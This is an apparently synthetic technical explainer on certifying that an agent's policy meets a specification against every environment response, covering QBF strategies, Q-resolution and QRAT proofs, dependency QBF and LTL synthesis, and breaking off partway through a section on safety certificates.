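# Certifying that an AI agent's policy withstands every environment response

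## What a robustness certificate is

A robustness certificate is evidence, checkable by a small computer program, that an agent meets a stated requirement however its environment responds. The agent may be a controller in a circuit, a robot, or a language model with access to tools. Developers mostly judge such agents by running them in many situations and counting the failures, which doesn't show what happens in untested situations. A certificate covers every situation in a precisely described set, but none outside it. Hardware and protocol engineers have used such proofs for decades. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes them for AI systems in general. In its proposal, a world model describes the system's surroundings, a safety specification describes what must hold there, and a verifier either proves that the system satisfies the specification in that model or bounds the probability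 that it does.

### Policies, environments and the claim

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action from what it has observed so far. Researchers who treat the interaction as a game call it a strategy. The *environment* answers each action with a response, such as a sensor reading or a reply from a server. The finite, alternating sequence of actions and responses so far is the *history*, and the whole sequence, which may never end, is a *run*. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) models both sides as functions. The policy maps sequences of environment states to actions, and the environment maps sequences of actions to states. Together, the two functions determine exactly one run. If the environment also involves chance, they determine a probability distribution over runs instead.

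The *specification* is the formal condition that every run must satisfy. *Reactive Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Klein, 2018) uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares a communication bus between two clients. Either client may send a request at any step, and the arbiter replies with grants. The specification requires that the two clients never hold a grant at the same time and that a grant eventually follows every request. Finkbeiner and Klein write this in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A policy with only two internal states can keep granting the bus to one client and switch when the other requests it. This policy satisfies the specification for all of the infinitely many possible patterns of requests.

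"Every pattern of requests" is the *environment class* in this example, meaning the stated set of environments over which the guarantee holds. Most classes are narrower. Aminof and colleagues mention a robot whose map supplies the assumption that if it is in Room 1 and moves, it will next be in Room 1 or Room 4. They allow any non-empty set of environments as a class. If the class were empty, every policy would satisfy every specification and the guarantee would be worthless. Someone may unknowingly write an assumption that no environment can satisfy, such as "the agent will eventually perform this action" when the agent is free never to perform it.

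A class of environments can also be too large. No policy can meet a useful specification in every possible environment, because in some environments every policy fails. Short of that extreme, it is safe to choose a class that is larger than necessary, because a policy that meets its specification throughout a class also meets it throughout any smaller class within it. For this reason, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends world models that overestimate, where feasible, what the surroundings might do. However, an overly large class may rule out policies that would have done well in the real environment.

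With $\pi$ for the policy, $E$ for the environment class and $\varphi$ for the specification, the claim reads:

$$\exists \pi \;\; \forall e \in E : \text{ every run of } \pi \text{ in } e \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

In words, there is a policy such that, for all environments in the class, every run satisfies the specification.

### Why the order of choices matters

Take two true/false variables. The environment sets $a$, the agent sets $x$, and the agent wants to make this formula true:

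$$(a \lor x) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot x).$$

The left bracket fails when both variables are false and the right one when both are true, so the agent wins exactly when $x$ differs from $a$. If the environment moves first and the agent sees the result, the agent always wins by playing $x = \lnot a$. If the agent must move first, it cannot guarantee a win, because the environment can set $a$ to the same value as $x$. Putting $\forall a\, \exists x$ in front of the formula therefore gives a true statement, while $\exists x\, \forall a$ gives a false one, although the formula and the agent's goal are the same in both.

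Statements of this form are *quantified Boolean formulas* (QBFs), logical formulas in which "there exists" or "for all" governs each variable. Logicians read them as games in which the players set the variables from left to right. *Backdoors for Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2026) states that the formula is true exactly when the "there exists" player has a winning strategy. It is false exactly when the "for all" player, here the environment, has one, so the environment's winning strategy is a witness that the agent fails. In the order $\exists x\, \forall a$, that strategy is the function $a = x$, which refutes every choice the agent could make. *Solving QBF by Clause Selection* (2026) gives small strategies of this kind, each written as a function of the opponent's earlier move.

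The general claim above begins with "there exists a policy", which looks like the losing order. It is not, because the object that comes first is a whole function rather than a single move. The statement $\forall a\, \exists x\; \varphi(a,x)$ is equivalent to

$$\exists f\; \forall a\; \varphi(a, f(a)).$$

The designer commits to $f$ in advance, but its output can still depend on $a$ during play. Whether the designer can win depends on which earlier moves $f$ may take as its argument. *Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (2026) makes the same point about quantifier order, which changes the domain of these functions. If $a$ is visible, there are four candidates for $f$ (always true, always false, copy $a$, negate $a$), and one of them wins. Hiding $a$ leaves only the two constants, and both lose.

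So a guarantee has to specify the timing of moves as well as the rules. Papers differ on who moves first. In the 2018 paper by Aminof and colleagues, the environment moves first in each round, while *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) has the agent move first. As the two-variable game shows, a proof for one timing does not carry over to the other without further argument.

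Hidden information has the same effect as moving early, because an agent that cannot tell which environment it is in has to behave identically in all of them until some observation separates them. In *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025) describe a beetle that must reach the north-east corner of a small grid, past a fountain that throws it in a random direction. The beetle has to move the same way on all tiles of one colour, and differently on blue tiles than on yellow ones. Heck and colleagues first find a colour rule that works for one fixed starting cell, then require a single rule for three possible starting cells. The rule they find for all three sends the beetle east on red and blue and north on green and yellow.

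### Testing, verification and synthesis

Heck and colleagues also picture the problem as a table with a row for each policy and a column for each environment. A tick means that the policy does well enough in that environment, and a policy is robust if its whole row is ticked. *Testing* fills in some cells of one row. *Verification* determines whether every cell in that row is ticked. *Synthesis* searches the table for a fully ticked row or shows that none exists.

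Testing can yield a real mathematical guarantee, though a different one. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) assumes that environments come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. The method learns a policy on one set of sampled environments, evaluates it on a second set, and derives a bound on the risk that the policy falls short in a fresh environment from the same distribution. A simplified case gives the flavour. Suppose a policy passes in all of 1,000 independently drawn environments. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, it fails in at most about 0.3 per cent of environments drawn the same way. (The method itself also has to allow for error in measuring performance within each sampled environment.)

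Whether 0.3 per cent is small depends on who chooses the cases. An opponent looking for failures will not sample at random, and Go programs of superhuman strength have lost to opponents trained against them. *Provably safe systems* (2023), an essay arguing that proofs are the route to controllable AI, says that evaluations can prove that a system has problems but never that it has none.

Verification starts with a given policy, so the claim to check no longer contains "there exists", only "for all". In the two-variable game, substituting $x = \lnot a$ into the formula gives $(a \lor \lnot a) \land (\lnot a \lor a)$, which is true for both values of $a$. *QFUN* (2017), a paper on solving QBFs with machine learning, defines a winning strategy for the "there exists" player as one that, when substituted, turns the formula into a tautology, a formula that is true under every assignment. When verification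 fails, it usually provides useful information. For example, model checking, the standard automatic method for finite systems, produces a counterexample, which is a run of the policy that violates the specification.

Synthesis keeps both quantifiers. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) attributes its difficulty to their alternation, since for every input there must exist some output, at every step as the system runs. When no policy wins against the whole class of environments, a designer can settle for what *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) calls a best-effort strategy. This is a strategy for which no alternative does at least as well against every environment and strictly better against at least one. Such a strategy is a sensible goal for an agent, but its guarantee is weaker than what a robustness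 certificate proves.

### Certificates and checkers

The general notion of a certificate is older than its use for agents, and arithmetic supplies the cleanest case. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, describe *certifying algorithms*, which return with each answer a witness that the answer is correct. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Dividing shows that 18 is a common divisor, but not that it is the greatest. So the program also returns the integers 4 and −5, and anyone can confirm that

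$$18 = 4 \cdot 252 - 5 \cdot 198.$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. A buggy program that answered 9 could not produce such a pair, because every whole-number combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output and $w$ the witness. Alkassar and colleagues require that $y$ be correct whenever $x$ is a legitimate input and $w$ passes the check for $(x, y)$. For agents, $x$ is the environment class together with the specification, $y$ is the policy, and $w$ is the certificate. The *checker* is the program that performs the check. It is *sound* if it accepts only policies that meet the specification against every environment in the class. It is *complete* if every such policy has a certificate that the checker accepts.

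Safety depends only on the checker's soundness. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. If a sound checker rejects some good certificates, its users miss some true results but are never misled. Completeness is also unattainable in general. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given formal theory. For finite games the only obstacle is size, since one can in principle list every response.

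### Why the solver can stay untrusted

Finding a policy and its certificate takes a large program, the *solver*, whose many heuristics and optimisations can contain bugs. These bugs don't undermine the guarantee if the solver's output has to pass a sound checker, because a wrong answer comes with a certificate that fails or with none. The solver can therefore use any method, even a neural network that guesses. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) applies this idea to a mathematical result that needed heavy computation. It treats the search program as an "untrusted oracle" and checks its certificate with a much simpler, formally verified program. The paper calls whatever people still have to examine by hand, including specifications, the *trusted base*.

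A certificate matters most for claims of the form "no environment in the class makes this policy fail". Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, explains why using satisfiability solvers, which are programs that look for values that make a formula true. A solver that finds such values can show them, but one that reports that none exist has no values to show. The certificate for a negative answer is instead a chain of small steps. Philipp's example has four clauses that must all hold: $x \lor y$, $x \lor \lnot y$, $\lnot x \lor y$ and $\lnot x \lor \lnot y$. If $x$ is false, the first clause forces $y$ to be true, which violates the second. So $x$ must be true, but then the third clause forces $y$ to be true, which violates the fourth. The certificate lists the clauses in the order they are used, so the checker can follow the steps without searching.

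Philipp had AI agents write a full set of solver modifications, checkers and proofs, and accepted a solver's answer only when a verified checker approved its certificate. The solvers turned out to be faulty. For example, clasp declared a problem with two solutions unsolvable. In 15,693 runs of a related solver, both of Philipp's checkers accepted the proof 15,662 times. The other 31 runs produced no valid proof, so the scheme lost coverage instead of accepting unproven answers, as a sound scheme should.

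Checkers have bugs too. One widely used proof checker accepted a "proof" that $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2)$ has no solution, although setting $x_2$ to true solves it. Alkassar and colleagues had run into the same problem in LEDA, a library of graph algorithms. LEDA's documentation takes 15 pages to cover one algorithm for matchings (sets of edges that share no endpoint). The checker for that algorithm fits on one page, but it never tested whether the proposed edges belonged to the graph. Alkassar and colleagues and Philipp all address this by proving the checker correct, which is feasible because checkers are so much simpler than solvers. *Provably safe systems* is more optimistic and predicts that a few hundred lines of human-written code will be enough. Philipp's fast checker for plain propositional proofs takes 7,677 lines, and the one for richer theories takes 45,908. Nobody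 can confirm that so much code is correct just by reading it, so confidence in these checkers has to come from their correctness proofs.

A sound checker can still approve a valid proof of the wrong problem. Philipp found a solver that ignored commands withdrawing some assumptions, so it solved a different problem from the one in its input file and produced a valid proof for that problem. The checker must therefore read the original problem itself rather than rely on the solver's version. For an agent, the checker must read the deployed policy, the environment class and the specification directly. No checker can determine whether the specification expresses what people want.

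### How hard a claim is to check or decide

Complexity theory measures such problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. Polynomial growth, meaning growth no faster than some fixed power of the size, counts as manageable. Four classes recur in work on certificates:

- *NP* contains the claims that, whenever they are true, have a short certificate which a program can check in polynomial time, such as "some assignment makes this formula true".
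- *coNP* is the mirror image: whenever the claim is false, a short refutation exists, as with "every assignment makes this formula true", which a single bad assignment refutes.
- *PSPACE* contains the claims that a program can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, and deciding whether a QBF is true is among the hardest of these.
- *Doubly exponential time* (2EXPTIME) allows running times that grow like $2^{2^n}$, which is about 4 billion steps for $n = 5$ and about 18 billion billion for $n = 6$.

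A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. According to *On QBF Proofs and Preprocessing* (2013), deciding whether a given strategy wins a QBF is coNP-complete. A losing strategy therefore has a short refutation, which is one sequence of opposing moves that beats it. No known form of proof is always short for winning strategies, and most researchers believe that none exists. Certificates can therefore be very large even when checking them is routine, and some of the propositional proofs that Philipp checked run to 4.6 gigabytes.

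Finkbeiner and Klein report that synthesizing a policy from an LTL specification is 2EXPTIME-complete, while verifying a given policy is in PSPACE, but they doubt that this comparison is fair to synthesis. The size of the policy counts as part of the input in verification, whereas the synthesis bound depends only on the size of the specification. Some short specifications can be satisfied only by very large policies, so part of the doubly exponential time is spent writing the policy down.

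## Finite games: certificates from quantified Boolean formulas

When a game ends after a fixed number of rounds, a single quantified Boolean formula (QBF) can describe all its runs, and a winning strategy for that QBF is a policy that withstands every response. Jussila, Biere and colleagues note in *A First Step Towards a Unified Proof Checker for QBF* that QBFs can model every finite two-player game. Solvers were unreliable when they wrote. Programs at competitions often disagreed about whether a hard formula was true, so a majority vote among them had to serve as the answer.

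### From a game to a formula

Suppose the game lasts $k$ rounds. Let the true/false variables $a_t$ encode the agent's action in round $t$, $e_t$ the environment's response, and $s_t$ the state of the game before that round. Three ordinary formulas describe the game: $I$ the starting state, $T$ the rules that lead from one state to the next, and $G$ the states in which the agent has won. The QBF is

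$$\exists a_0 \forall e_0 \cdots \exists a_{k-1} \forall e_{k-1}\; \exists s_0 \cdots s_k :\; I(s_0) \land \bigwedge_{t<k} T(s_t, a_t, e_t, s_{t+1}) \land G(s_k).$$

The moves and the rules determine the state variables at the end of the prefix (the list of quantifiers), so nobody really chooses them. The formula contains one copy of $T$ per round, so its length grows in proportion to $k$. The number of runs grows much faster. With one true/false response per round, 20 rounds allow 1,048,576 sequences of responses.

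The encoding needs an exception that makes the formula true whenever the environment gives a response that its class forbids. Without this exception, if $T$ has no next state after a forbidden response, no values of the state variables satisfy the formula, and the environment wins by giving that response.

The formula above describes a *contingent plan*, in which each action may depend on the responses so far. A *conformant plan* is a fixed list of actions that the agent carries out without observing anything. Its formula has all the actions in front:

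$$\exists a_0 \cdots a_{k-1}\; \forall e_0 \cdots e_{k-1}\; \exists s_0 \cdots s_k :\; \ldots$$

A robot in a corridor of three cells doesn't know which cell it starts in. A step to the left moves it one cell, or leaves it in place if it is already at the left wall. The plan "left, left" therefore brings it to the leftmost cell from any starting cell. Here "for all" ranges over the starting cell, which takes two true/false variables to encode. These variables have four combinations, one of which doesn't correspond to a cell, so the formula needs the exception just described.

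### The even-number game

A smaller game is enough to show the certificates in full. The agent sets $x_0$ to 0 or 1, the environment sets $y$, and the agent sets $x_1$. The agent wins if the number of ones is even. The game needs no state variables, because the winning condition refers directly to the moves. Four of the eight outcomes have an odd number of ones, and each of the following clauses rules out one of them:

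$$\exists x_0 \forall y \exists x_1 : (\lnot x_0 \lor y \lor x_1) \land (x_0 \lor \lnot y \lor x_1) \land (x_0 \lor y \lor \lnot x_1) \land (\lnot x_0 \lor \lnot y \lor \lnot x_1).$$

One winning strategy is $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = y$. Substituting it makes $\lnot x_0$ true, which satisfies the first and last clauses. The middle two clauses become $\lnot y \lor y$ and $y \lor \lnot y$, which hold for either value of $y$. The play contains no ones when $y = 0$ and two when $y = 1$.

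The game has no conformant plan. If the agent fixes both of its moves in advance, the environment can always make the number of ones odd by setting $y = 1$ when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are equal and $y = 0$ when they differ.

### Functions as certificates

Both of these strategies are certificates. The functions in a winning strategy are usually called *Skolem functions* if the "there exists" player wins, which makes the QBF true, and *Herbrand functions* if the "for all" player wins, which makes it false (Beyersdorff, Janota and colleagues, 2021, *Quantified Boolean Formulas*).

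A checker for Skolem functions performs two checks, which Heule, Seidl and Biere describe separately in *Solution Validation and Extraction for QBF Preprocessing*. The first substitutes the functions into the formula and tests whether the result holds for all values of the environment's variables. The second confirms that no function uses an environment move that comes later in the game. In the even-number game, the functions $x_0 = y$ and $x_1 = 0$ pass the first check, since $y + y + 0$ is always even, but the agent can't use them because it has to set $x_0$ before it sees $y$.

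It is easy to check whether a function looks ahead, but the substitution test is coNP-complete, so for large games it can itself require a solver. Jussila and colleagues test one clause at a time. For example, suppose the strategy violates $x_0 \lor \lnot y \lor x_1$. Then $x_0 = 0$, $y = 1$ and $x_1 = 0$, but the strategy sets $x_1 = y = 1$, a contradiction. The contradiction is immediate here, but deriving one in a large game may take millions of steps, so the solver's answer needs its own proof. Jussila and colleagues point out that if a certificate included a refutation for each clause, it could be checked in time polynomial in its size. Their own certificates did not yet include these refutations.

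The size of the functions depends heavily on their representation. In an example from Heule and colleagues, the environment sets $x_0, \ldots, x_n$ and the agent must output the running parities, meaning whether the number of ones so far is odd. Expressing the last parity in clauses over only the environment's variables takes $2^{n+1}$ clauses, or about two million for $n = 20$. A circuit can compute each parity from the previous one, so its size grows linearly with $n$. Certificate tools therefore store strategies as circuits.

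### Q-resolution proofs

The other kind of certificate is a step-by-step proof that a formula is false. To use it for an agent that wins, one first negates the formula. Negation swaps the quantifiers and reverses the winning condition, so the even-number game becomes "for all $x_0$ there exists $y$ such that for all $x_1$ the number of ones is odd":

$$\forall x_0 \exists y \forall x_1 : (x_0 \lor y \lor x_1) \land (\lnot x_0 \lor \lnot y \lor x_1) \land (\lnot x_0 \lor y \lor \lnot x_1) \land (x_0 \lor \lnot y \lor \lnot x_1).$$

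The agent is now the "for all" player and tries to make the formula false. A proof that the formula is false shows that the agent wins the original game.

*Q-resolution* derives new clauses by two rules. *Resolution* takes a clause with an existential variable $p$ and another with $\lnot p$, removes $p$ and $\lnot p$, and joins what remains. For example, $A \lor p$ and $B \lor \lnot p$ give $A \lor B$. *Universal reduction* deletes a universal variable (negated or not) from a clause if no existential variable in that clause comes later in the prefix. The "for all" player sets such a variable after all the clause's existential variables are set, and can always choose the value that doesn't help satisfy the clause. The "there exists" player must therefore satisfy the rest of the clause. A proof is complete when it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

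For the negated game, six lines are enough:

| Line | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\lnot x_0 \lor \lnot y \lor x_1$ | from the formula |
| 2 | $\lnot x_0 \lor y \lor \lnot x_1$ | from the formula |
| 3 | $\lnot x_0 \lor \lnot y$ | line 1, deleting $x_1$ |
| 4 | $\lnot x_0 \lor y$ | line 2, deleting $\lnot x_1$ |
| 5 | $\lnot x_0$ | lines 3 and 4, resolving on $y$ |
| 6 | empty clause | line 5, deleting $\lnot x_0$ |

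A checker only has to compare each line with the one or two lines it comes from and enforce the side conditions. Beyersdorff and colleagues give the example $\forall x \exists y : (x \lor \lnot y) \land (\lnot x \lor y)$, which is true because $y$ can copy $x$. Resolving the two clauses on $y$ yields $x \lor \lnot x$, and deleting both $x$ and $\lnot x$ would then leave the empty clause, wrongly proving the formula false. Q-resolution prevents this by forbidding clauses that contain both a variable and its negation.

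Balabanov and Jiang, in *Unified QBF Certification and its Applications*, cite the result that a QBF has a Q-resolution refutation if and only if it is false. But Heule and colleagues warn that a proof can be exponentially larger than the solver's work, making it impractical even to write down.

### Extracting the strategy

A proof that the agent wins has limited use without the policy. Balabanov and Jiang showed how to compute the policy from a Q-resolution proof in time proportional to the proof's length. Each universal reduction in the proof deletes a variable from a clause, and their method turns it into an instruction to make the deleted part false whenever the rest of the clause is false. If several instructions for a variable apply, the policy follows the earliest one in the proof.

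In the example, line 6 is always false, so the agent must make $\lnot x_0$ false and sets $x_0 = 1$. Line 3 is false when $x_0 = 1$ and $y = 1$, and the agent then sets $x_1 = 0$. Line 4 is false when $x_0 = 1$ and $y = 0$, and the agent then sets $x_1 = 1$. Together this gives

$$x_0 = 1, \qquad x_1 = \lnot y.$$

Every run now has exactly two ones. The strategy differs from the earlier one because the proof used only two of the four clauses. A proof from the other two clauses gives the strategy $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = y$.

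The method works in every play in which the agent follows the instructions. The proof contains the empty clause, which is always false, so some line of the proof must be the first that is false in that play. This line can't come from resolution, because a resolvent is false only if one of the two clauses it was derived from is false. It can't come from a reduction either, because the agent has made the deleted part false, so the line before the deletion would also be false. The first false line must therefore be a clause of the formula itself, which means the agent has won.

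Beyersdorff and colleagues describe another approach, in which the agent keeps the proof and consults it during play. After each environment move, a program simplifies the proof under that move and reads the agent's next action from the result. For example, if the agent has set $x_0 = 1$ and the environment answers $y = 1$, line 1 shrinks to $x_1$, so the agent sets $x_1 = 0$.

The even-number game was easy to negate, but negating a long list of clauses usually requires many new variables. Jussila and colleagues negated problems that three solvers could each finish within 600 seconds, and the negated versions either exceeded that limit or took considerably longer. But for a group of circuit-design problems with short negations, Balabanov and Jiang found that extracting functions from the negated formula was more reliable than extracting them from the original. Solvers can also avoid negation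 by using a mirror-image proof system for true formulas, which combines "and" terms instead of "or" clauses. The same extraction method works there.

### Checking the extracted policy

The extraction program may have bugs, so a checked proof does not guarantee a correct policy. The usual safeguard is to substitute the extracted circuit into the formula and give the result to a propositional solver. This brings back the coNP-complete test, which is often the slowest step of the procedure, according to *Polynomial-Time Validation of QCDCL Certificates* (Peitl, Slivovsky and Szeider, 2018).

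They avoid the search by reusing the Q-resolution proof. In the example, the task is to show that the circuit for $x_0 = 1$, $x_1 = \lnot y$ makes the negated formula false for every $y$. Suppose line 3 were false, so that $x_0 = 1$ and $y = 1$. The circuit then sets $x_1 = 0$, which violates line 1, a clause of the formula. So line 3 must hold whenever the agent follows the circuit and the formula is true. The same reasoning works for every reduction, and each step only fills in values forced by earlier ones. This produces an ordinary propositional proof, proportional in length to the Q-resolution proof, that existing checkers can verify in polynomial time.

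Peitl and colleagues tested the method on 835 proofs that one solver had produced for three sets of competition problems. They allowed 1,800 seconds and 7 gigabytes of memory for each validation. Their results add up to 736 certificates validated by the new method. The better of two propositional solvers validated 726 using the same circuits and 694 using circuits extracted by an older tool. On the same circuits, the new method validated more certificates than that solver for true formulas (247 against 232) but slightly fewer for false ones (489 against 494). Peitl and colleagues call the improvement "robust, albeit modest". Polynomial time also doesn't guarantee a quick answer, since 99 of the certificates remained unvalidated.

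The check that Peitl and colleagues describe can accept an invalid certificate. Their checker receives the formula together with clauses that are supposed to describe a circuit, and the check succeeds if the combination is unsatisfiable. If a faulty tool adds the contradictory clauses $x$ and $\lnot x$ instead, the combination is unsatisfiable regardless of the game. A further step must therefore confirm that the added clauses define functions and that each function depends only on the moves it is allowed to use. Peitl and colleagues suggest that this may require formally verifying part of the extraction program.

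### Preprocessing and QRAT

Most solvers work on a formula that a separate program, the *preprocessor*, has simplified. A proof about the simplified formula certifies nothing about the original unless the simplification has a proof too.

One important simplification replaces a "for all" variable with two copies of the formula, one for each value of the variable. In the even-number game, the agent's last move becomes two variables, $x_1'$ for its answer to $y = 0$ and $x_1''$ for its answer to $y = 1$. The clauses then reduce to requiring that $x_1'$ equals $x_0$ and $x_1''$ differs from $x_0$. No "for all" remains, and the new variables are the entries in the table of a Skolem function. Beyersdorff and colleagues report that Q-resolution proofs can justify most preprocessing steps but not this one.

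Heule and colleagues designed a proof system called QRAT (quantified resolution asymmetric tautology) to cover these steps. A QRAT proof is a list of changes to the formula, each of which preserves its truth value. The main rule applies to a clause $C$ that contains an existential literal $l$ (a variable or its negation). For every other clause $D$ that contains $\lnot l$, the checker takes $C$ without $l$ and adds the remaining literals of $D$ whose variables come no later in the prefix than $l$'s. If each clause built this way follows from the rest of the formula by forced values alone, $C$ is redundant and can be added or deleted.

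This rule proves the original even-number game true in four deletions. The first removes $\lnot x_0 \lor y \lor x_1$, using $l = x_1$. Two clauses contain $\lnot x_1$. Combining the first clause with each of them gives one clause that contains both $x_0$ and $\lnot x_0$, and another that contains both $y$ and $\lnot y$. Both results are always true, so the checker accepts the deletion. The second deletion removes $x_0 \lor \lnot y \lor x_1$ in the same way. The remaining two clauses contain $\lnot x_1$, and no clause with $x_1$ is left to combine them with, so the checker lets us delete both. This leaves an empty list of clauses, which is true.

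The strategy comes from reading the deletions backwards. The procedure starts with an arbitrary constant for each of the agent's variables, restores the clauses one by one, and adjusts the function for $l$ whenever the restored clause would otherwise fail. The redundancy condition guarantees that the adjustment breaks no other clause. The last two clauses require $x_1 = 0$. Restoring $x_0 \lor \lnot y \lor x_1$ changes this to "$x_1 = 1$ exactly when $x_0$ and $y$ differ", and restoring the final clause changes nothing more. The constant for $x_0$ stays arbitrary; $x_0 = 0$ gives the first strategy, and $x_0 = 1$ gives the one from the Q-resolution proof.

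Heule and colleagues added QRAT proofs to a preprocessor called bloqqer, which on its own solved 37 true and 41 false formulas from a 2012 benchmark set. Their checker accepted all 78 proofs. Checking took on average twice as long as solving for true formulas, but was considerably faster than solving for false ones. An earlier version of bloqqer, which other researchers had restricted to steps with resolution proofs, solved only 22 of the 37 true formulas. Checking the extracted Skolem functions can take far longer than solving the formula. For one formula, solving took about 11 seconds, extraction 76 seconds, and checking the functions 352 seconds.

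Every QRAT proof that a formula is true yields Skolem functions in polynomial time. Chew and Slivovsky state in *Towards Uniform Certification in QBF* that a general polynomial-time method for extracting the winning strategy from QRAT proofs that a formula is false exists only if every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time, which most researchers think very unlikely. A short QRAT refutation can therefore prove that every policy loses, yet give the designer no practical way to compute the environment strategy that defeats them all. For the same reason, someone who wants a policy shouldn't rely on a QRAT refutation of the negated game.

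### The search for a common proof format

Propositional solvers have a standard proof format with formally verified checkers. According to Chew and Slivovsky, QBF solvers have none because their methods differ so much that each solver practically works in its own proof system. They propose a much more general system, extended QBF Frege, which consists of textbook propositional logic, a rule for introducing abbreviations, and universal reduction. They show that a program can translate proofs from several other systems into it in polynomial time, and strategy extraction remains possible.

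Its abbreviations can block later universal reductions, because a variable $v$ that stands for a formula involving $y$ depends on $y$. *Better Extension Variables in DQBF via Independence* (Chew and Peitl, 2025) allows abbreviations that hold only under a condition, such as "if $y = 1$, then $v$ equals $x_1 \land y$". When the condition holds, $y$ is known to be 1, so a function for $v$ can use that constant and does not need to depend on $y$. This change makes the system strong enough to reproduce QRAT proofs and most other techniques for QBFs. But strategy extraction from refutations is lost, again unless PSPACE problems have polynomial-time solutions. A format general enough for every solver may therefore not provide the strategies that make some weaker formats useful.

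The 2025 system was theoretical. Chew and Peitl (2026) bring it closer to practical use in *Strong (D)QBF Dependency Schemes via Pure Paths with Applications to Proof Checking*. They start from DQRAT, an extension of QRAT that had been defined but not implemented, and add a rule for recognising when a choice doesn't need to depend on a particular environment move. They prove that the result is as strong as the 2025 system and implement a prototype checker, DQRAT-check.

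### Dependency QBF: choices that see only some moves

The prefix of a QBF puts all moves in a single order, and each choice can depend on every earlier move. This suits a single agent that remembers what it has observed. Moves that the agent never sees can go at the end of the prefix, after its last action. A single order doesn't work for two agents with separate sensors, or for one agent that forgets, because one choice may depend only on $e_1$ and another only on $e_2$.

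A *dependency QBF* (DQBF) instead gives each existential variable an explicit list of the universal variables it may use. Chew and Peitl (2026) illustrate this with a pair of formulas. Written with $a$ for the agents' choices and $e$ for the environment's, one of them is

$$\forall e_1 \forall e_2\, \exists a_1(e_1)\, \exists a_2(e_2) : (e_2 \lor a_1) \land (\lnot e_2 \lor \lnot a_1) \land (e_1 \lor a_2) \land (\lnot e_1 \lor \lnot a_2).$$

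The clauses require $a_1$ to differ from $e_2$ and $a_2$ to differ from $e_1$. The formula is false because $a_1$ can depend only on $e_1$, and $a_2$ only on $e_2$. Swapping the two dependency lists makes the formula true, with $a_1 = \lnot e_2$ and $a_2 = \lnot e_1$.

As before, a certificate for a true DQBF is a set of circuits, one for each choice. To check it, one confirms that each circuit reads only the variables on its list, substitutes the circuits into the formula, and tests whether the result always holds. But the circuits can be much harder to find. Deciding whether a DQBF is true is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of claims that, when true, have certificates of up to exponential length that a program can check in exponential time.

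The symmetry between the players disappears for false DQBFs. In the example, the environment can defeat any particular pair of functions by setting $e_1 = 0$ and giving $e_2$ the value that $a_1$ takes when $e_1 = 0$. But no single choice of $e_1$ and $e_2$ defeats every pair. For instance, the agents succeed against $e_1 = e_2 = 0$ by always playing 1. The environment therefore has no winning assignment to present as a certificate, and showing that the formula is false requires comparing different runs. When $e_1 = 0$ and $e_2 = 0$, the clause $e_2 \lor a_1$ forces $a_1 = 1$. When $e_1 = 0$ and $e_2 = 1$, the clause $\lnot e_2 \lor \lnot a_1$ forces $a_1 = 0$. The agent choosing $a_1$ cannot tell these runs apart, so no policy can answer both correctly.

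## Games without end: certificates for agents that keep running

A bus arbiter runs indefinitely, but a QBF contains one copy of the rules per round, so it can describe such an agent only up to some cut-off. The theory of endless games began in 1962, when the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a formula relating an endless stream of inputs to an endless stream of outputs, and builds a circuit that satisfies it while answering each input as it arrives. *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007) credits Robert McNaughton with first describing this as a game between the source of the inputs and the circuit. In 1969 Büchi and Landweber proved that an algorithm can determine the winner and compute a finite-memory winning strategy for that player. A policy for infinitely many rounds can therefore be a finite object that a checker can read. Church had not limited his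 question to finite-state machines, but researchers narrowed it after Büchi and Landweber's result, as *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) recounts.

### From a formula to a machine

Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop give a small example in *SemML 2.0* (2026), a paper on their tool for LTL synthesis:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(r \leftrightarrow \mathbf{X}\, g).$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next step". The environment controls the request $r$ and the agent controls the grant $g$, so the agent must issue a grant one step after each request and at no other time. One bit of memory is enough. The agent stores whether a request came in the previous step and outputs that bit as $g$.

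To find this policy, a synthesis tool first translates the formula into an *automaton*, a finite machine that reads the run step by step and stores only what it needs to check the rest. After the first step, where the formula allows any value of $g$, three states are enough, namely "grant due", "no grant due" and "failed". The tool then turns the automaton into a game. In each round the environment chooses $r$, the agent chooses $g$, and the automaton changes state accordingly. The agent wins if the automaton accepts the resulting run. Finally, the tool solves the game and writes the winning strategy as a circuit or as a *Mealy machine*, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and input. In the example, the Mealy machine has two states, one for each value of the bit.

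The automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, so SemML builds it piece by piece and uses machine learning to predict which pieces matter. The result is still reliable, because a strategy that wins when every unexplored position counts as a loss also wins the full game.

The certificates described below prove claims about the game, which apply to the formula only if the automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. The program that translates the formula into the automaton is complicated, so it is safer to model-check the finished machine against the original formula. Křetínský and colleagues wrote their own model checker to validate SemML's output this way.

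### Staying inside a safe region

A *safety* specification requires that something bad never happens. Its certificate is a set of positions, and the checker tests four conditions:

- The set contains the starting position.
- It contains no bad position.
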